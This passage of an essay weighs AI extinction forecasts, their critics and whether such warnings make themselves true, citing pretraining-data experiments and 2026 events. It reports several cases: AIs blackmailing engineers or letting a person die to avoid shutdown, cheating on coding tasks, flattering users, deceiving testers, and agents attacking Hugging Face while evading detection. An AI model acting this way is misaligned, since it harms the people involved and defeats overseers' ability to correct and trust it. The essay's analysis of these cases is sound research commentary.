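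Barnett and colleagues think that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost nothing of this kind. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about existing AI systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof, which would be unreasonable. They say a theory that predicts only what a future superintelligence will do is "functionally unfalsifiable". They consider Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than to science, because the two build long chains of reasoning about an ideal, immensely powerful being, explain them with parables and end with a choice between salvation and extinction.

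The remark is unfair to some theologians. Maimonides treated prophetic promises as irrevocable partly so that a community could identify a false prophet, and ibn Kaspi proposed sorting predictions by whether they stated a condition. Barnett and colleagues are asking Yudkowsky and Soares for a similar test.

Developers train an AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its performance. In their central argument, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced creatures that like ice cream. They infer that training will likewise leave AIs with preferences nobody intended, and that sufficiently powerful AIs will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

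Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains very little of what ends up in a brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in the network. They think training is more like upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Upbringing is a better comparison than evolution in one respect, since it acts on the network that produces behaviour. But some children do reject what their parents taught them. If a single powerful exception would be fatal, a high rate of success is not enough, and the question is again whether people would get another try.

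The book's online appendix does cite current AIs that misbehave. In tests, one model resorted to blackmail and several chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. Others cheated on programming tasks, praised Hitler or flattered users excessively. Yudkowsky and Soares think their theory of alien drives predicts this behavior. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are all human failings, and that the cases are rare. Their reply weakens the claim that AI drives are alien more than it weakens the forecast. As one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay objected, a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, simply by wanting things that other people do not.

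Yudkowsky and Soares give less weight to good behaviour. They argue that developers repeatedly trained chatbots to sound friendly, so a friendly answer reveals little about what is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker of poisoning the home-made cookies he brings to work, since many motives could explain the gift. But people have long experience of coworkers, and they know that their employer did not hire him for his skill at appearing generous. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably say that a chatbot's misbehaviour despite such training is more informative than its friendliness.

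People who count serious incidents as evidence for their theory must also count quiet years against it. Suppose their theory gives a 60% chance of a serious incident in a given year, and the rival view gives 30%. Someone who starts with even odds should move to 67% for the theory after an incident, but fall to about 36% after a quiet year. The commenters who defend the book say that the worst behaviour, such as strategic deception, may not appear until models are very capable. That may be true, but it also makes the theory hard to test in time. Defenders can answer this objection only by saying which signs should come first, and at roughly what level of ability.

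Since Barnett and colleagues wrote, at least one serious warning sign has appeared. In July 2026, as Hollander recounts, 1,200 OpenAI agents helped plan and carry out a cyberattack on the software company Hugging Face, and took steps to avoid human detection. That is evidence against the idea that AIs misbehave only in trivial ways. But the attack was far less serious than a plot to kill everyone, and people did detect it, as gradual correction requires. Later evidence will be more informative, because patches that hold as models grow more capable would support Barnett and colleagues, while concealment that keeps returning in new forms would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

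Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, lists what remains unproved: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Researchers can learn something about the first and third from experiments, but they cannot safely test the second.

### Yudkowsky and Ehrlich

HumanProgress makes the same complaint when it asks for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong, and answers that he never will. That was a fair question for Ehrlich, who had named a decade. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast is conditional. It would become false if somebody built a superintelligence by present methods and people were still alive and in control long afterwards, but not just because a certain number of years had passed. This test is definite, but it would be reckless to run on purpose,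 and it excuses them from naming a date for any other failure.

The remark about kindergarten is easier to check, since a child conceived in 2022 will turn five in 2027 or 2028. "A fair chance" allows for survival, so healthy kindergarteners would not refute Yudkowsky, but they would be evidence against the short timetable he seems to have had in mind. Each later year in which superintelligence existed and did no great harm would be evidence against much more than the timetable.

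HumanProgress also judged in 2023 that superintelligence was nowhere close, and argued that chess computers are a poor guide because chess is a bounded game that a machine can play against itself millions of times. The chess argument is still sensible, but the judgment about superintelligence looks much weaker now, given how fast AI has advanced since then. The site's concern about false alarms deserves more weight. It argues that a pause would delay new medicines and so lead to deaths. If the danger were imaginary, the pause would have no safety benefit to offset those deaths.

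Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of general gloom by saying that MIRI worries about very few things besides AI, because very few things are so dangerous. This distinguishes them from people who expect every technology to end badly. They also insist that readers should judge the arguments and not the "dire-sounding stories". That reply is less convincing, because Barnett and colleagues complain that the book relies so heavily on its stories. A clear list of premises, with the evidence for each, would answer that complaint better.

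### What the warned had done by late 2026

The first large appeal was an open letter in March 2023, signed by more than 30,000 people, that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. No such pause followed. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how people then began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world.

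The attack on Hugging Face and the resignations and estimates of September 2026 renewed discussion of the subject. Senator Bernie Sanders called for laws to regulate the industry and slow development, and the Security Council heard from Altman and Amodei. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, reports opposition from strictly Orthodox rabbis, who see the technology as a threat to the social fabric. Their objection does not depend on a forecast of extinction.

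At least one company then gave up a planned release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In the Mishnah's sense this was a deed rather than sackcloth, because OpenAI delayed a product it could have sold. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its schedule had changed and its direction had not. The test results alone would explain the decision, whether or not anyone at OpenAI believed the catastrophe forecasts.

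Governments have promised less. On 9 November, according to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They agreed to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so they could go on building as before even if every signatory kept its word.

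Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported this as an appeal, with no commitment from anyone. Guterres was joining those who had given warnings, and he had no power to decree anything. By early December 2026 no government had adopted the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for, and the leading companies were still training more capable models.

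## Whether AI warnings help to cause what they predict

By late 2026 most of the companies and governments that had heard warnings about AI had not done what the warners asked. Some critics think the warnings have even made catastrophe more likely. They see AI forecasts as more like self-fulfilling prophecies, which come true because people believe them, than like Jonah's. They say that talk of catastrophe has made AI look impressive, spurred people to build it, convinced others that resistance is hopeless, or given AI models a bad example to copy.

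Yudkowsky and Soares's warning could affect whether people build a superintelligence and, separately, whether it kills everyone if they do. The warning could make people more likely to build one, mainly by advertising the technology or spurring competition, though hurried developers would also have less time to make it safe. It could also make a superintelligence more likely to kill everyone if it put a bad example in the training data.

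### Fear as advertising

In the column that Religion News Service reprinted, Johnson quotes the main proponents of the claim that warnings advertise AI. The science writer Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that those who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem. In their book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna accept that some signatories of public statements about AI risk are sincere, but argue that others use the danger to attract money, either for their own companies, as with Elon Musk and Sam Altman, or for a research centre, as with Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

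The charge fits Altman better than MIRI. A company gains customers if people think its product is powerful, whereas MIRI asks governments to stop anyone from making the product. MIRI depends on donors who are afraid of AI, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the danger but not to promote AI.

Johnson's example is a Super Bowl commercial in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, killing him in several ways. Amazon evidently thought this would not put buyers off. But the commercial is a joke about a fear that viewers do not take seriously, so it is poor evidence that people who believe in the danger want to buy the product.

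Nirit Weiss-Blatt made a similar case in *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* (Techdirt, 2023), with a better comparison, to alarm about manipulation on social media. The journalist Joseph Bernstein had pointed out that this alarm helped Facebook sell advertising, since advertisers would like a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Weiss-Blatt thinks that a machine that might become superintelligent attracts investors and recruits in the same way.

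The writers in *The Atlantic* and Techdirt may be right about some executives' motives, but that does not show that the warnings worked as advertising. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of the boom. ChatGPT drew interest and investment to generative AI, and the speed of development then made more people worry about extinction. The order of events supports this, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the open letter asking for a pause came four months later. Investors could also try the product themselves. Warnings may have added to its appeal, but nobody quoted here has measured by how much.

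### Building it first

There is better evidence that warnings influenced the people who founded the companies. The philosopher and historian Émile Torres collected much of it in a 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. In 2006 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Summit, an annual meeting on the promise and danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. Hassabis approached the investor Peter Thiel, another founder of the summit, who gave the new company $1.85 million. In 2011 Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century".

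The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn became convinced of the danger of AI by reading Yudkowsky. He invested early in DeepMind and in 2021 led the $124 million funding round that helped start Anthropic. Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and announced his own AI company four months later. Altman wrote that year that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the field in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Torres grants that Altman was partly teasing, but the other evidence supports Altman's claim.

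OpenAI and Anthropic have both given AI's risks as a reason for building it. OpenAI's founding announcement, in December 2015, said that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage, and that the world would need a leading laboratory willing to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Its 2018 charter added that advocacy would not be enough and that OpenAI had to work at the forefront of AI. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, says it builds advanced models partly because some safety research requires them.

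Warnings about AI can give people a reason to build it. A founder who thinks that somebody will create AGI anyway, and that a careless builder would be disastrous, concludes that he should build it himself. His rivals then have one more competitor to fear. King Laius made a similar mistake when he tried to escape a prophecy that his son would kill him. He abandoned the infant Oedipus, who grew up not knowing his father and later killed him.

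In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. The promise depends on one company recognising that another is ahead and trustworthy, which is hard to imagine of companies whose founders started them because they distrusted the existing ones.

Torres goes further and finds it plausible that there would be no race to AGI without these warners, but this is doubtful. Hinton and others developed the underlying methods for reasons unrelated to Yudkowsky, and a program that can write and code would have attracted money anyway. The warnings more probably affected who started the leading companies and how early. They also brought people who worry about safety into those companies. No one can check whether a later race among less worried founders would have been more dangerous.

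The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus extends the argument to governments. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that forecasts of imminent AGI gave the companies free publicity and led the White House to think language models were critical to national survival. He connects this with the government's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, then turned to OpenAI, which in Marcus's view signed a weak contract. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the forecasters never considered what such officials would do with a technology they had been told was "the hinge of history".

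Marcus says only that the hype was "perhaps in part" the reason for Hegseth's aggression. An army has its own reasons to want software that can analyse intelligence or steer drones. Marcus's argument also relies on his belief that the forecasters had grossly oversold the technology, and his 2025 list of things language models could not do quickly became outdated. If AI is as powerful as the forecasters said, officials would have found that out without them.

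He has identified a real difficulty, though. A warning that AI could overpower humanity also implies that AI is powerful, and a listener can believe that while ignoring the danger. Jonah's warning did not have this problem, because it contained nothing that the king of Nineveh could have wanted for himself.

### Despair and indifference

Dario Amodei fears the effect of believing that doom is inevitable. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, he calls this "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Jaspers had said much the same about people who were certain of war.

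Both outcomes can occur on one curve. Suppose people do nothing if they hear there is no danger or no hope, but make an effort in between. Let the announced chance of disaster be *p* and the resulting chance be 1 − 2.5*p*(1 − *p*).

| Announced chance | Resulting chance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 40% | **40%** |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 77.5% |
| 100% | **100%** |

In this example, only forecasts of 40% and 100% come true. A forecast of 90% is still too pessimistic, because some people act, but it leaves them in far more danger than a forecast of 50% would. Making the forecast more alarming reduces the risk up to a point and then increases it, and only a forecast of certain doom fully causes what it predicts.

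It is unclear whether people react this way to AI. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as beneficial. They were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms.

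Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already doing. Their result counts against it, at least for individuals who read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that officials and funders may behave differently, since they have limited money and attention to divide. The evidence on fatalism is indirect. The headlines did not make readers less concerned, but a person can be more worried about something and still think that nothing can be done.

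Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, came closer to measuring action. They tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about jobs and about children did best, and messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. The result is more credible because they believe the extinction risk is real and want the public to demand regulation, so they had no motive to find the extinction messages weak.

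Their explanation is less secure. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers they have never experienced, but much of the research they cite is older and about other subjects. They also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did move the public, and they suggest that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is plausible, but they came up with it after the fact.

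Trippenbach and colleagues report polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, while online searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very rare. This looks more like the state Dupuy described, in which people know of a danger without quite believing in it, than like despair. Most people who hear these warnings seem to carry on as before, so the warnings probably do not help to cause what they predict by making the public despair. Fatalism could still matter among the few thousand people who build or regulate AI, whom a public survey would hardly reach.

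### What the models read

A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, in a stage called *pretraining*. Developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant, which is called *post-training*. In March 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that pretraining might teach a model to misbehave. If the training text contains many predictions that powerful AIs will deceive and resist people, the model may come to act that way when it is told that it is an AI.

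A few cases suggest that AI warnings could help to cause what they predict. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Anthropic found while training Claude 4 that the model sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own safety papers. The model had probably been trained on transcripts from that research that were online, and Anthropic had to train the behaviour away. But Turner told Transformer that the general problem was still "pretty hypothetical".

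In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AIs facing a high-stakes choice behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

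Tice and colleagues then told the models that they were AI assistants and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one scenario, based on a passage of *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and has to choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. They had written the invented documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios, which came mostly from articles. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

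| What the model read | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The figures support Turner's hypothesis, but they are weaker evidence against people who give warnings than the word "self-fulfilling" implies. Random choice would score 50%, so even the model trained on extra stories of hostile AI showed no clear preference for the bad option. Those stories had no effect on the unmatched questions. Filtering helped, but it removed film villains and neutral discussion of AI as well as warnings, so the improvement cannot be attributed to removing warnings alone.

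After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that reading about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. But when they added the documents about badly behaved AIs only towards the end of pretraining, the harm was larger and could persist after post-training.

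The researchers acknowledge that their models were far behind the best ones, that they could not afford to repeat each run, and that choosing between two written options is not the same as acting. The stories of good behaviour lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points on average.

Anthropic has studied the question in its own, much more capable models. In earlier tests, Claude 4 had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that its safety training had covered conversations but not situations where it acted on its own, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories of admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related tests, training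 on a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct from 22% to about 1%.

Anthropic said on social media that it believed the original source of the model's blackmail was text portraying AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Simon Lermen objects in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* (a hyperstition is a fiction that makes itself real) that the research does not show this. The model could have learned blackmail from the many stories in which humans do it, and good examples would have overridden that lesson too.

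A later experiment makes Lermen's alternative more plausible. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person starts to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none of those in which the user stayed polite. Models can therefore learn bad conduct from text that never mentions AI, and removing every warning about AI would not remove that source.

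The AI Futures Project has an interest in the question because it published *AI 2027*. Its article *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's behaviour more than pretraining does, and that one more story makes very little difference. If the effect proves serious, the article says, companies should clean their data instead of asking everybody to stop discussing the danger. The results of Tice and colleagues weaken the first argument, because the effects of pretraining persisted through post-training, though their post-training was simpler than a large company's.

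The advice to act on the training is sound, and Turner agrees with it. After a reader asked for a disclaimer, he added one to his essay saying that pessimists should keep giving their opinions and that developers should change the training. Lermen argues that a company that trains on frightening stories and then builds a dangerous machine is morally responsible for the machine. If pessimists stayed silent, developers would also not know that they need to filter anything. A text can discuss the danger and still be useful. Many of the documents that improved the models of Tice and colleagues describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it.

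### Thiel and the Antichrist

Thiel, who helped fund DeepMind, has since made a theological case against warnings. In four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, recordings of which reached the press, he spoke about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of history. Thiel argues that the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and then offering a world government to prevent it. He named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. He does not deny that technology could destroy humanity, but he thinks that fear of destruction may lead people to accept a global tyranny that stops progress, which he considers just as bad.

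Thiel relies on 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where Paul writes that sudden destruction will come while people are saying "peace and safety". The verse suits his argument badly because the people in it feel secure and disaster surprises them, so they resemble those who believed Hananiah more than those who listened to Jeremiah. Thiel has to read the slogan as a promise made to frightened people. Theologians have also long been wary of matching such passages to living persons. Augustine, for example, admits in *The City of God* that he does not know what Paul meant by a power that holds the Antichrist back.

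The worry that warnings of doom could lead to tyranny does not depend on belief in the Antichrist. Defilippi shares it about doomsaying in general, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence would require decades of monitoring. But states can agree to restrict one technology without merging into a single government, as they did in the Montreal Protocol. Thiel also prophesies doom, since he foretells a tyranny in the hope that people will prevent it. His listeners can ask whether acting on his forecast would bring on the AI catastrophe Yudkowsky predicts, just as he asks whether acting on Yudkowsky's would bring on tyranny.

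### The record so far

The forecast that people would soon build very powerful AI looks partly self-fulfilling. In 2010 few respectable investors or scientists took AGI seriously. A small group believed it was coming, some of them feared it, and several then founded or funded the companies that made it a serious prospect. Strictly, Merton's definition requires the belief to have been false at first. Nobody knows whether it was, because others might have built the same systems a few years later.

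The forecast that AI will kill everyone has not come true, and the evidence that warnings make it more likely is weak. Warnings could most plausibly do so by making developers hurry. They could also have a smaller effect through the text used to train models, though developers can prevent much of this. It is too early to call the forecast self-defeating, since people have not stopped building AI. OpenAI's decision to shelve one model delayed a product by weeks.

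Turner's own warning has fared better. He said that predictions of hostile AI might help to produce it, and he listed experiments to test this. Within fourteen months, two groups had shown that stories about well-behaved AIs make models behave better, and Anthropic was using such stories to train Claude.
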